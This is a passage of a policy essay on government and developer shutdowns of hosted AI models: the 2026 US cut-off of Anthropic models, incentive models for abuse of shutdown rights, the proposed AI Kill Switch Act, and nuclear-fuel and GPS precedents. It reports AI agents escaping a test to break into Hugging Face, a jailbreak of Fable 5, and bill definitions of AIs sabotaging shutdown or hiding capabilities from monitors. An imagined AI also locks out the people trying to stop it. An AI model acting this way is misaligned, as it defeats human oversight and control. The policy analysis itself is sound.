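Christakis, a French law professor, accepts that the shutdown exposed a real dependence, but rejects the claim that Washington aimed a kill switch at Europe. He points out that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, including Americans. When the company refused, officials used the strongest legal tool available. Export controls distinguish foreigners from Americans, so the order did too. He adds that European authorities would also have faced pressure to act on a credible warning about a dangerous model. Reiners agrees that the order was a hasty response to an alleged jailbreak, and that Washington has better ways to coerce its allies.

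There is a third possibility, that the administration was punishing Anthropic. Hegseth, whose department was still fighting the company in court, celebrated the order. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Sacks and a White House official denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Each explanation predicts something different:

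| | Coercing allies | Security response | Punishing Anthropic | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses access? | Allies, while Americans keep it | Everyone, if possible | Anthropic's customers | Everyone |
| What ends the cut-off? | A concession by an ally | A technical fix | Submission by Anthropic | A fix, and promises by Anthropic |
| What happens to rival models? | Allies lose them too | Similar models face limits | Nothing | GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, but OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 |
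| Who gets access back first? | Allies that give in | Trusted defenders anywhere | No clear prediction | American organisations |

The coercion theory fits the evidence least well. According to an official account, Lutnick wanted the models offline for everyone, and the controls ended after Anthropic changed its safeguards, not after a European government made a concession. The EU joined Pax Silica during the shutdown, but assurances about chips had resolved its main reservation, and nobody has produced evidence that Washington offered the models in exchange.

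Sanctions offer a more precise way to coerce a foreign institution. After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he reportedly lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted. Microsoft first told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him, then corrected its testimony. Microsoft had reportedly warned the court to cut him off or lose service. Chavez contrasts this cut-off, which had a named target, with the general withdrawal of June. Khan's case is a better model of how Washington might pressure one ally.

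The return of Mythos 5 fits the security explanation less well. Christakis relies heavily on Americans having lost the models too, which was no longer true of Mythos 5 from 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's second letter, which readmitted a list of organisations together with their foreign employees. A French engineer at an American company on the list could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but a foreign organisation that the administration had approved for Mythos weeks earlier still had to wait. If officials wanted to help trustworthy defenders, nationality was a poor way to find them. Even so, officials could have favoured Americans without trying to extract a concession from everyone else.

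The possibility that the shutdown was punishment is harder to dismiss. GPT-5.5 could reproduce what had alarmed officials about Fable 5, yet it stayed on sale. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might simply be an "attitude fix" by Anthropic. But OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. The jailbreak may have frightened them, and their dislike of Anthropic may have made them readier to act.

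In any case, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its new models, quicker reports of jailbreaks, staff to work on the government's priorities and computing power for government research. Most of these promises concern safety or security, so they do not amount to leverage in the strict sense. But Lutnick said that the government had been working to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with US interests, which could cover much more than cyberattacks.

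The next cut-off would be more informative. If Washington uses these powers as leverage, it should cut off access during disputes over tariffs or territory and restore it to countries that give way. If it uses them for security, cut-offs should follow new technical findings and apply to similar models from any company. A government concerned only with security could also promise allies that it would never withhold AI over a trade dispute, since the promise wouldn't prevent anything it wanted to do. Washington's refusal to give Viola a guarantee is therefore evidence that it wants leverage, but the evidence is weak, because he seems to have asked for more than that promise and any government might hesitate to guarantee access to a model that could turn out to be dangerous.

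Reiners believes Washington wants to keep the option of using its dominance when convenient, so a European buyer can accept his account of June and still fear a future order. Edward Fishman, who studies economic coercion at the Council on Foreign Relations, sympathised with the safety reasons for the June restrictions, but told Reuters that the administration's tariffs and sanctions against friendly countries made its reassurances hard to accept.

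### Statements and contracts

Most foreign reactions were statements of intent, and some of the policies that people linked to the shutdown predated it. The European Commission had already proposed its technological sovereignty package, which includes rules that would in some cases require government agencies to replace foreign cloud and AI services with European ones. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had said that one aim was to make sure nobody held a kill switch over Europe's critical systems. Canada released its AI strategy in the week of the order, too early for it to be a response. Bracy mentions a *Wired* article about dozens of European governments, companies and organisations that were leaving American technology suppliers or planning to, but he was writing within a week of the order, so the order is unlikely to have caused so many decisions.

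According to Reiners, by October the EU and Canada were looking for ways to work together and explore alternatives to American AI, but this too was only a plan. Open-weight models spread quickly in the second half of 2026, but their low price explains that at least as well as fear does. About two weeks after the shutdown, the EU decided to join Pax Silica, which was a firmer act than any of the speeches and brought Europe closer to the American supply chain.

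It is unclear how many buyers, if any, cancelled a contract or moved spending because of the June shutdown. A public tender that excluded American hosted models and cited the shutdown would be good evidence, but large tenders often take more than six months. Companies can respond faster by arranging a second supplier, as Hengesbaugh's advice implies. That would leave few public traces, because a bank can pay for a backup without cancelling Claude.

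## Can a shutdown right be written so that it cannot serve as leverage?

After the June shutdown, the European Union asked Washington to guarantee its access to American AI but did not get even an informal promise. A guarantee would have been hard to believe, because whoever can stop a dangerous model can use the same ability to cut off a customer who has fallen out of favour. A developer that hosts a model must be able to refuse individual accounts, if only because some customers stop paying. It can use the same control to pressure a hospital, and its government can order it to do so.

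A shutdown right creates a commitment problem. The developer wants to promise that it will stop the model only for safety reasons, and customers want to believe it, but the developer can break that promise for as long as it runs the model. A contract or law therefore has to penalize abuse and make it easy to expose.

### What a credible limit needs

Suppose a developer wants to train its next model on a hospital's patient records, and the hospital refuses. The developer cuts off the hospital's access, cites a vague safety concern and hints that the concern would disappear if the hospital were more cooperative. This pays if

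cG > R + rF

where (with invented figures):

- c is the chance that the hospital gives in (50 per cent);
- G is what the concession is worth to whoever decides on the cut-off ($20 million);
- R is the revenue lost during the cut-off ($0.1 million);
- r is the chance that somebody establishes that there was no safety reason (10 per cent);
- F is the penalty for abuse ($5 million).

The left side is $10 million and the right side is $0.6 million, so the developer has a strong incentive to abuse its power. A well-written contract can change all five quantities.

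Observable triggers raise r. Under most of the triggers in Anthropic's terms, a reviewer could ask only whether the company's belief was reasonable. A better trigger would be an event that leaves records, such as an agent logging in to a computer outside the customer's network without permission. But a list of such events will omit dangers nobody has foreseen.

Whoever decides on a cut-off should gain nothing from it, which makes G zero. The decision could go to an outside testing laboratory that earns the same fee whatever it finds. But an outsider may be too slow to stop agents that spread within hours, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. A contract could therefore let the developer impose a cut-off alone on any serious suspicion, but require it to end after 48 hours unless the outsider confirms a trigger.

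Whether a shutdown right can serve as leverage depends partly on what happens if nobody acts. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the think tank CNAS for AI chips that would run only with a valid "operating license". If such licences expired, the issuer could stop a buyer's chips by failing to renew one, and a reviewer would have no shutdown order to examine. Buyers are safer if service continues by default and any cut-off expires unless somebody justifies it.

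Equal treatment raises R. If a developer has 1,000 customers who each pay $1 million a year, cutting off one of them for a week costs it about $19,000, while cutting off all of them costs about $19 million. The rule must also cover how access is restored, because a developer could cut off everyone and then restore its favourites first. The rule can still allow exceptions, such as keeping hospitals connected when a shutdown would harm them more than the fault would, if the contract defines the exempt uses in advance.

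Quick review and a fallback both reduce c, because a hospital has little reason to give in if it expects to regain access soon or can work adequately without it. For many customers, the review would have to finish within days, well before the end of the 45 days of negotiation in Anthropic's standard terms. The fallback also has to be outside the developer's control. For example, a trustee could hold a copy of an older model and release it to the customer if the developer could not justify the cut-off.

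A penalty raises F, but if it is too large, a developer may hesitate to stop a model that really is dangerous. The contract should therefore penalize bad faith more heavily than honest error. It could also void any concession that a customer makes during a cut-off, so that the developer would have nothing to gain from cutting the customer off.

If review and a fallback cut c to 5 per cent, and clear triggers raise r to 60 per cent, the left side of the inequality falls to $1 million and the right side rises to $3.1 million. Abuse is then no longer profitable, even though the developer can still single out one customer.

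A government is harder to deter because when it orders a cut-off, the developer loses the revenue, and F is zero unless a law creates a penalty. Apart from damage to the country's AI industry, the government then has nothing to lose by using a shutdown as leverage, so any chance of a useful concession makes it worthwhile. No contract with Anthropic could have prevented the June shutdown.

### What a selective cut-off reveals

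Even without knowing why a cut-off happened, a buyer can often find out who lost access. As an illustration, suppose a developer says it has found a fault in a model, and a customer initially thinks leverage and safety are equally likely motives. A developer seeking leverage will usually cut off only its target, so the customer gives a selective cut-off a 90 per cent probability under leverage. A fault is in every copy, so a selective cut-off has only a 20 per cent probability under safety, which allows for exempt hospitals and for flaws in a feature that few customers use. If the cut-off turns out to be selective, the probability of leverage becomes

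0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 82%.

If everyone loses access, it becomes

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 11%.

Selectivity is much more informative here than in the earlier illustration of commercial cut-offs, which allowed for safety cut-offs aimed at one customer's misuse.

A general shutdown is reassuring only if the developer could have cut off some customers and not others. If it cannot separate them, it must stop everyone whatever the motive, and the probability of leverage stays at 50 per cent. This makes the June shutdown hard to interpret. The order singled out foreigners, which suggests leverage, but everyone lost access because Anthropic could not check nationality. According to one official, Lutnick wanted the models offline for everyone. A customer who believes the official should treat the shutdown as general, and one who doubts the official should give more weight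 to the wording of the order.

Developers could also learn to disguise leverage as a general shutdown once they knew that customers found general shutdowns reassuring. This would cost the developer with 1,000 customers $19 million a week, and few concessions would be worth that much, but it would cost a government less.

### When only one customer is dangerous

Consider again the company whose AI sales agent breaks into competitors' records. Stopping the model for everyone else would be absurd, so a safety cut-off is certain to be selective. With the same 90 per cent figure for leverage, the probability of leverage after a selective cut-off is

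0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47%.

The customer has learned almost nothing from being singled out. A rule that banned selective cut-offs would prevent some leverage, but it would force the developer to choose between tolerating the break-ins and cutting off thousands of innocent customers.

Evidence of what the company did is more useful. Suppose an outside reviewer with access to the logs confirms the misuse in 95 per cent of sincere safety cases and 10 per cent of leverage cases. If the reviewer confirms the misuse, the probability of leverage falls from 47 per cent to about 9 per cent; otherwise, it rises to about 94 per cent.

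A developer may wait for a real offence and use it as a pretext. If it can find one in half of the cases where it wants leverage, the probability of leverage is still about 32 per cent after the reviewer confirms the misuse. The reviewer therefore also has to check how the developer treated other customers who did the same thing. OpenAI could not make that comparison when Anthropic cut it off, because it had no access to other customers' records. For misuse, equal treatment means the same response to the same conduct, and somebody has to be able to compare customers without revealing one customer's secrets to another.

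### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Unlike a contract, a law can limit the government. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would create a formal procedure for emergency shutdowns. It would require companies to be able to stop a model from producing answers, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would write the detailed rules and could order a company to use these abilities.

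The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, offer it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Monique Bhargava of Reed Smith told TechTarget that she reads this as covering the main developers and the first companies to build systems on their models, but not ordinary businesses that use ChatGPT.

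Read literally, the revenue test could exclude the newest models. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" means a single model, the law would not have applied to Fable 5 until 2027 at the earliest. The drafters probably meant the developer's AI business as a whole, but the text does not make this clear.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. There are four kinds:

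- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

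*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a competing bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Kill Switch Act has a lower threshold, but it requires the harm to have already happened.

The bill meets some of the requirements for a credible limit better than others:

| Requirement | What the bill provides | What it leaves out |
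|---|---|---|
| Observable triggers | Four kinds of incident | A minimum level of harm for three of them |
| A decision-maker with nothing to gain | The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the head of national intelligence | Anyone outside the government |
| Equal treatment | Action must be proportionate to the incident | A ban on choosing customers by nationality or rivalry |
| Quick review | The company can petition the Secretary, and can ask a court for review | A pause during review, or any appeal for customers |
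| Fallback | The Secretary must consider backups and earlier versions | A duty to provide them |
| Penalty for misuse | None | Any penalty for an unjustified shutdown |

### Incidents and orders

Deaths, financial losses and failed shutdown commands leave records, but an unintended goal is harder to establish. It is still debatable whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face had goals of their own. The definition also has no minimum level of harm. A customer-service agent that gave refunds against company policy to close complaints faster might count as pursuing an unintended goal, and a Secretary looking for a pretext could find many similar examples.

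The bill would apparently not have covered either of the incidents its sponsors cite. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the bill addresses the problems caused by both the Hugging Face break-in and the Anthropic models that Commerce had shut down. But the break-in began in a test, and the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and under the bill it must take place in a controlled environment. The government could argue that the agents left the test when they reached the internet, but the bill does not say where "other structured testing" ends.

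The order of events probably explains the mismatch. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026), the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Lieu and his co-sponsor, the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill on 23 July and cited the attack as an example of the danger.

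On the public evidence, the June jailbreak would not have qualified either. Researchers had shown that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards, but the model had not resisted a shutdown, pursued a goal of its own or caused mass harm. Requiring an actual incident protects buyers from shutdowns based on speculation, but it also makes the government wait for some dangers to materialise. The protection is also incomplete because the bill leaves export-control law unchanged, so Commerce could still send the same letter after the bill became law.

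Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, promises that the government would "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do", but the bill only requires the Secretary to consider a graduated system when he writes the rules. Such a system could include slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving its users to an earlier version. He must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. An emergency order has to be proportionate to the incident, but the bill does not require the Secretary to try a milder measure first or to explain why one would fail.

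### Whose accounts could the government suspend?

The required capability would include suspending any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identified as posing a risk of a covered incident, a violation of law or a breach of the model's terms of service. Developers write those terms, and both Anthropic's and OpenAI's forbid customers from building competing products. A safety law would therefore require developers to maintain the means to enforce a commercial rule.

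Hosted developers can already suspend accounts, so the requirement alone changes little for them. The greater concern is that an emergency order may include any of the listed actions. After one real incident, the Secretary could order a developer to suspend a customer who was merely at risk of breaking the terms. The proportionality requirement should prevent this if the customer had nothing to do with the incident, but someone would have to object, and the bill gives only the company the right to do so.

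Suppose the Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend a German engineering firm's access. Anthropic would have 48 hours to petition the same Secretary to reconsider, and the suspension would continue in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. Anthropic could also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order within 60 days of receiving it. The firm itself could not petition the Secretary or seek court review. It could ask Anthropic to appeal, but Anthropic might not want to quarrel with the government over one customer.

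Court review could easily take longer than the shutdown itself. The petition alone can take a week, and the bill gives the court no deadline. The June shutdown lasted less than three weeks, while the D.C. Circuit ruled on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic more than six months after it was made. An order also doesn't expire, so the government could leave it in force without justifying it again.

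Judges might also accept the Secretary's reasons too readily. Tuli (2026) uses the Pentagon case in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* to argue that courts must distinguish genuine national-security judgements from pretextual ones. That distinction would matter a great deal to the German firm, which would want a court to examine the Secretary's motive.

The bill improves in one respect on what happened in June, when customers could read the government's letter only after a news organisation published it. As soon as practicable after an order, the company would have to tell users, where it could, about the order and how it might affect them. The Secretary would also have to report to Congress on the incident and the decision. But the notice would not have to include the evidence, the report would have no deadline, and the public could not use freedom-of-information law to obtain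 the non-public information that companies submitted.

The bill's penalties all encourage compliance. A company could owe up to $2 million a day for breaking its general requirements and up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the maximum penalty would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. That gives it a strong reason to obey a doubtful order immediately and contest it later. The bill sets no penalty for an official who misuses the power or for a developer that cuts off a customer for its own reasons.

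### Who could the law reach later?

The Secretary would have to revise the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days of the law's passage and every year after. Yearly revision makes sense when the cost of computing changes quickly, but a buyer with a five-year contract could not know whether the law would still apply to its supplier in the third year. The Secretary would not have to revise the definition of a covered incident. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes CISA as setting rules on incidents too, but the bill's text appears to leave changes to that definition to Congress.

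If applied literally, the bill would even force Anthropic to build a remote switch into the Pentagon's copies of Claude. Anthropic says those copies have no such switch, and the Pentagon had said it feared one. The bill would require a covered company to be able to stop its covered technology, and it does not exempt copies installed on a customer's own systems. The Secretary would probably exempt the military, but a foreign bank with an installed copy would have less reason to expect an exemption.

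Lieu told CNBC in August that the bill would not affect open-weight models as written, though he did not rule out including them in an alert system later. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, he called them "a difficult problem" because users can change a downloaded model however they like. A large company that hosts an open-weight model might still meet the definition, since the bill covers operators as well as developers. But the bill would not cover a buyer that runs its own copy, and those copies are the hardest to stop.

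### Is a mandatory switch a weakness?

Security critics argue that the bill would make AI systems more fragile. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article, compares the bill with the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. The chip let the government read otherwise private communications, and within a year researchers found a flaw that let unauthorised people exploit the access mechanism. The article acknowledges that Clipper threatened secrecy, whereas a kill switch threatens availability, but argues that in both cases the government creates one security problem to solve another.

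The comparison is strongest for installed models, where a remote command would give attackers a new way in. It is weaker for hosted models, which their developers can already switch off. Under the bill, the government would send an order to the company and would have no direct connection to the model, so attackers would still have to break into the developer's controls, as they do now. The risk could grow if companies responded to the law by building one fast command that stopped everything, because an attacker who captured it could interrupt thousands of businesses at once. Requiring two people at the company to approve that command would reduce the risk.

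The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), by writers who describe themselves as lawyers and technologists, also warns of new risks to critical infrastructure. It argues for rigorous testing, security by design and resilience instead. It opens with an imagined AI that attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it. A switch on those servers would not help, but one outside them, such as on a data centre's power supply, still could. Testing and resilience would be valuable with or without the bill, and neither stops an agent that has already escaped.

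CyberScoop also objects that CISA would have too much discretion, and that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous an agent is. Both criticisms have some merit. A small company's cheap model could do more damage than an expensive one with good safeguards. But revenue is at least easy to check, and a vaguer test of "dangerousness" would give officials more discretion over whom to target.

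The bill only partly answers the questions that Klaassen and Frazier say lawmakers have left open. It puts the Secretary in charge of the switch, but an order could cover anything from one account to an entire model. Whether a shutdown was justified would depend on how the Secretary interpreted words such as "goal" and "concealment".

Lieu's main reply is that the government already shuts down AI, and does it badly. He says Commerce had to improvise in June with a trade law that had no risk thresholds or graduated options. Rozenshtein had criticised the shutdown on similar grounds, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises. This is a good argument for having a procedure, but it would support this bill better if the bill required the government to use the new procedure instead of export controls.

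Lieu also compares the bill with product recalls and with the feature that lets owners erase a stolen iPhone. The iPhone comparison supports his case less than he thinks, because the owner decides when to use the feature. Recalls are closer, since a government agency can act against the manufacturer's wishes. But a recall normally applies to every unit with the defect, and the agency publishes the reason, which are two of the protections the bill lacks.

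An act of Congress would at least provide clear legal authority. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concluded before the bill existed that federal agencies would need new legislation to license AI models, but that ordinary administrative procedure might be too slow for AI. The bill addresses the delay by letting the government act first and hear objections later. That is reasonable for the first few hours of an emergency but much harder to defend for an order with no expiry date.

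### Would customers welcome it?

Supporters and critics of the bill make opposite predictions about how it would affect demand for AI agents. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, says that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will "win customers their competitors can't". CyberScoop questions whether any foreign government would want American agents if the law required a remote kill switch, and expects the bill to reinforce European fears.

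Beall and the article could both be right about different customers. An American retailer worried about runaway agents may like a supplier with a tested emergency procedure, while a European ministry worried about Washington would see a new power for a government it distrusts. Neither offers evidence of what buyers have done. The sponsors cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring the shutdown capability, but those voters were American and may welcome their own government having a power that a German buyer would resent.

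The buyers TechTarget describes want to be able to stop an agent themselves. The bill would not give them that ability because, as Bhargava points out, the government would decide when and how to intervene. She expects some industry opposition because the capability would be costly to build, but she sees broad bipartisan interest in a narrow solution.

### Where the bill stands

At the end of November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. On 18 November House Democrats, who will control the House from January, elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post. If the bill fails this year, he will have to reintroduce it, but from a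 stronger position.

A new version could come much closer to a credible limit without weakening the government's power to act in an emergency. An order could expire after seven days unless an independent panel confirmed the incident, and customers could have the right to give the panel evidence. Congress could remove breaches of terms of service from the grounds for suspending an account, and forbid officials to demand anything except a remedy for the danger in return for restoring access. It could also apply these rules to any export-control order that shuts down a hosted model.

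American customers might find such a law convincing, because they could hold their government to it in court. Foreign customers would still depend on a panel that the United States had appointed and on a law that Congress could repeal. To reassure them, the United States would probably have to give a foreign reviewer some say in whether a shutdown continued, which no American administration would accept easily.

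## Have such promises been kept and believed before?

Governments have long had the power to stop dangerous things while trying to reassure the people who depended on them. Sellers of nuclear fuel wanted to cut off any country that used its reactors as cover for a weapons programme. The US military wanted to deny satellite navigation to its enemies without driving away civilian users. Aviation regulators ground aircraft they think are unsafe, but airlines keep buying aircraft despite that risk.

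### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium, and the plants that make it can, with fairly small changes, make uranium for bombs. Supplier governments would therefore like other countries to buy their fuel instead of enriching their own uranium. But a country that fears a political cut-off has a reason to build its own plant. Fear of developer shutdown may similarly push AI buyers towards open-weight models.

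Cut-offs of nuclear fuel for purely political reasons have been rare. UNIDIR's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a United Nations study that describes the situation in late 2009, counts two. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States briefly postponed deliveries to every customer, including those with no connection to India's programme. In the other case, Iran had bought a stake in Eurodif, a France-based enrichment company. Iran pulled out after its 1979 revolution but later demanded its share of the uranium. Eurodif refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990, and Iran regards the refusal as political.

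The count leaves out cut-offs meant to stop weapons from spreading. UNIDIR considers such cut-offs legitimate under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1977, for example, Canada stopped shipping uranium to Japan and the European Community until they accepted stricter controls. Canada was applying pressure for a safety purpose, but its customers still lost their deliveries.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, now owns a reserve for countries that lose their supply. It keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. That is enough for one full core of a typical large reactor or three routine refuellings, according to Jawerth, in *Fully Stocked and Operational*. The investor Warren Buffett and several governments paid for it. A country can draw on the reserve only if it meets the IAEA's conditions:

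- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of uranium to a nuclear power plant;
- the country cannot get the uranium from the market, another government or anyone else;
- the agency's latest safeguards report concluded that the country had not diverted any declared nuclear material;
- the agency's board is not considering any problem with the country's safeguards;
- the country has a comprehensive inspection agreement that will cover the uranium.

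The agency's Director General decides whether a request meets these conditions, so no supplier government has to approve it. The buyer pays the full cost of restocking the bank and can use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor.

In *From Theory to Reality*, Harvey describes the Director General as a neutral third party but admits that countries the agency has criticised, such as Iran, may disagree. A hostile government could make a false accusation to block a rival's request for fuel. The 35 countries on the board could reject the accusation by majority vote, but a country is ineligible while the board is considering its case, so even a baseless complaint might delay the fuel.

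John Ritch, then head of the World Nuclear Association, doubted that the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank would help. World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* reports his objection that nobody had explained why a country that other governments had refused to supply would get fuel from "the same governments" through the IAEA. The bank largely avoids this problem because the IAEA already owns the uranium and the suppliers have delivered it. But a factory elsewhere still has to turn the uranium into fuel for the buyer's particular reactor, and a government could forbid the factory to do so. The uranium also has to leave landlocked Kazakhstan. World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium* mentions a transit agreement with Russia, and the IAEA has another with China.

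### Why some countries distrusted it

Many developing countries suspected that the offer of fuel was a way to keep them from enriching uranium, and some early proposals would have required them to give up enrichment. UNIDIR reports fears of a suppliers' cartel, and Rajaraman writes in *Despite qualms, fuel banks hold promise* that some countries feared "political blackmail" by whoever controlled a bank. The agency responded by dropping the requirement and promising in its plan that a country could use the bank without giving up any right to enrich.

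That helped the plan through the board but did not win over its firmest opponents. In November 2009 the board approved a similar reserve, which Russia keeps at Angarsk in Siberia, by 23 votes to eight. In December 2010 it approved the agency's own bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. Horner's country-by-country record in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* shows that none of the eight opponents switched to voting yes. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained the second time, Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the board, and Pakistan was absent. India and Kenya moved from abstaining to voting yes, but India said it wanted to take part as a supplier.

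The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024) reported that nobody had asked for the uranium by August 2024, although the bank had been fully stocked since December 2019. Those years included Russia's invasion of Ukraine, after which many customers tried to stop buying from one of the world's largest enrichers. The lack of requests therefore suggests that the ordinary market coped well, but it is little evidence of whether the bank would work if the market failed.

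It is also hard to show that the bank has persuaded any country not to enrich. The United Arab Emirates, one of its donors, renounced enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States, but that was before the board had approved the bank. Harvey points out that a government that wants enrichment for prestige, or to keep open the option of a weapon, can still pursue it.

### A promise about export licences

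A fuel reserve helps a buyer after a cut-off. An enrichment bond, which Britain proposed and the IAEA board approved in March 2011, is meant to make cut-offs less likely. The model agreement in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011) is between the supplier's government, the buyer's government and the agency. The supplier's government promises not to suspend or revoke the export licence unless its international obligations or its published licensing standards require it. Either government can ask the Director General to confirm that the buyer still meets conditions much like the bank's. If the Director General cannot, the licence is suspended until the buyer qualifies again.

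No court would punish a government that broke the promise, and the agreement leaves disputes to negotiation. But Harvey argues that if a supplier cut off a buyer the agency had just certified, it could be accused of acting for purely political reasons. In the earlier model of a supplier tempted to use a cut-off as leverage, certification therefore raises r, the chance that somebody establishes that there was no safety reason, but it adds no penalty beyond embarrassment.

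The bond also has a gap, because a government's published standards include its own legislation, which it can change. The change would at least be public, and other customers would see that it might affect them too.

### GPS and Galileo

The American military runs the GPS satellites, whose signals anyone can use for free. Until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signals less accurate through a feature called Selective Availability, so a civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. On 1 May 2000 President Clinton announced that this would end at midnight, and the typical error fell to between 10 and 20 metres. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) recalled a 1996 commitment to end the practice by 2006.

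The Pentagon gave up Selective Availability, which could only degrade the GPS signal everywhere at once, because it had found a way to deny GPS to an adversary in a chosen area. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000), Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defence, explained that the United States would not turn the feature off until it had this ability. In his example, the replacement could affect the Balkans without affecting Berlin or Athens. Money would not say how it worked, but he said the decision to use it would go to the White House.

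When the United States stopped degrading GPS for the whole world, civilian users gained accuracy, but a country worried about being singled out gained little reassurance. The degradation had affected Americans too, who would be harmed much less if GPS were denied in only one region.

The United States has kept its promise about Selective Availability. It did not turn the feature back on after the attacks of September 2001 or during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, according to the US government's page *Selective Availability*. On 18 September 2007 it announced that the next generation of satellites, GPS III, would not have the feature. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Permanently Discontinues Procurement Of Global Positioning System Selective Availability* (2007) said this would remove a source of uncertainty that had worried civilian users around the world. According to Air & Space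 Forces Magazine, a government advisory board had concluded that keeping the unused feature bred international mistrust while alternatives to GPS were emerging. The first GPS III satellite did not launch until December 2018.

Europe's plans for its own system, Galileo, predate both announcements. The European Commission's *Galileo*, published on 10 February 1999, gave several reasons for building it. Relying on foreign systems for safety-critical navigation raised "serious problems of both sovereignty and security". Users might also face service changes or high charges they could not resist, and European companies might lose their share of a global market the Commission thought could reach €40 billion by 2005. The existing systems also had technical weaknesses, such as poor reception in cities and the far north.

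The Commission had been willing to develop a joint system if Europe received firm guarantees against disruption and a full role in controlling it. The United States refused to share control of GPS, mainly for military reasons. In July 1999, EU ministers asked for a detailed study of Galileo, and in March 2002 the EU decided to develop it.

Clinton's announcement fell between those two decisions and did not change Europe's course. In late 2000, CORDIS's *Galileo project set to continue* quoted the Commission as calling a separate constellation of satellites a "prerequisite for the EU's independence". Two weeks before the 2002 decision, the Commission was still warning against dependence on an American monopoly, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission warning 'rings alarm bell' for consequences of Galileo failure* (2002). CORDIS's *No need for Galileo says USA* reported Washington's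 statement that it would oppose anything that reduced its ability to deny signals to enemies in a crisis. That statement can only have confirmed that Washington still had that ability.

Woodward and Rogoyski cite satellite navigation as evidence that the possibility of denial is enough to drive buyers away. Europe's Galileo system only partly supports their claim. Europe wanted jobs and a share of the market as well as security, and might have built the system even if it had trusted every American promise. Europeans also kept using GPS. The Commission wanted Galileo to work alongside it, and modern phones use both. Galileo gave Europe an expensive backup, and its first services did not begin until December 2016.

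Europe mainly wanted to be the one in control and did not object to switches as such. EUR-Lex's *Satellite navigation* explains that the plans for Galileo included controlled access so that an enemy could not use the system in wartime.

### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

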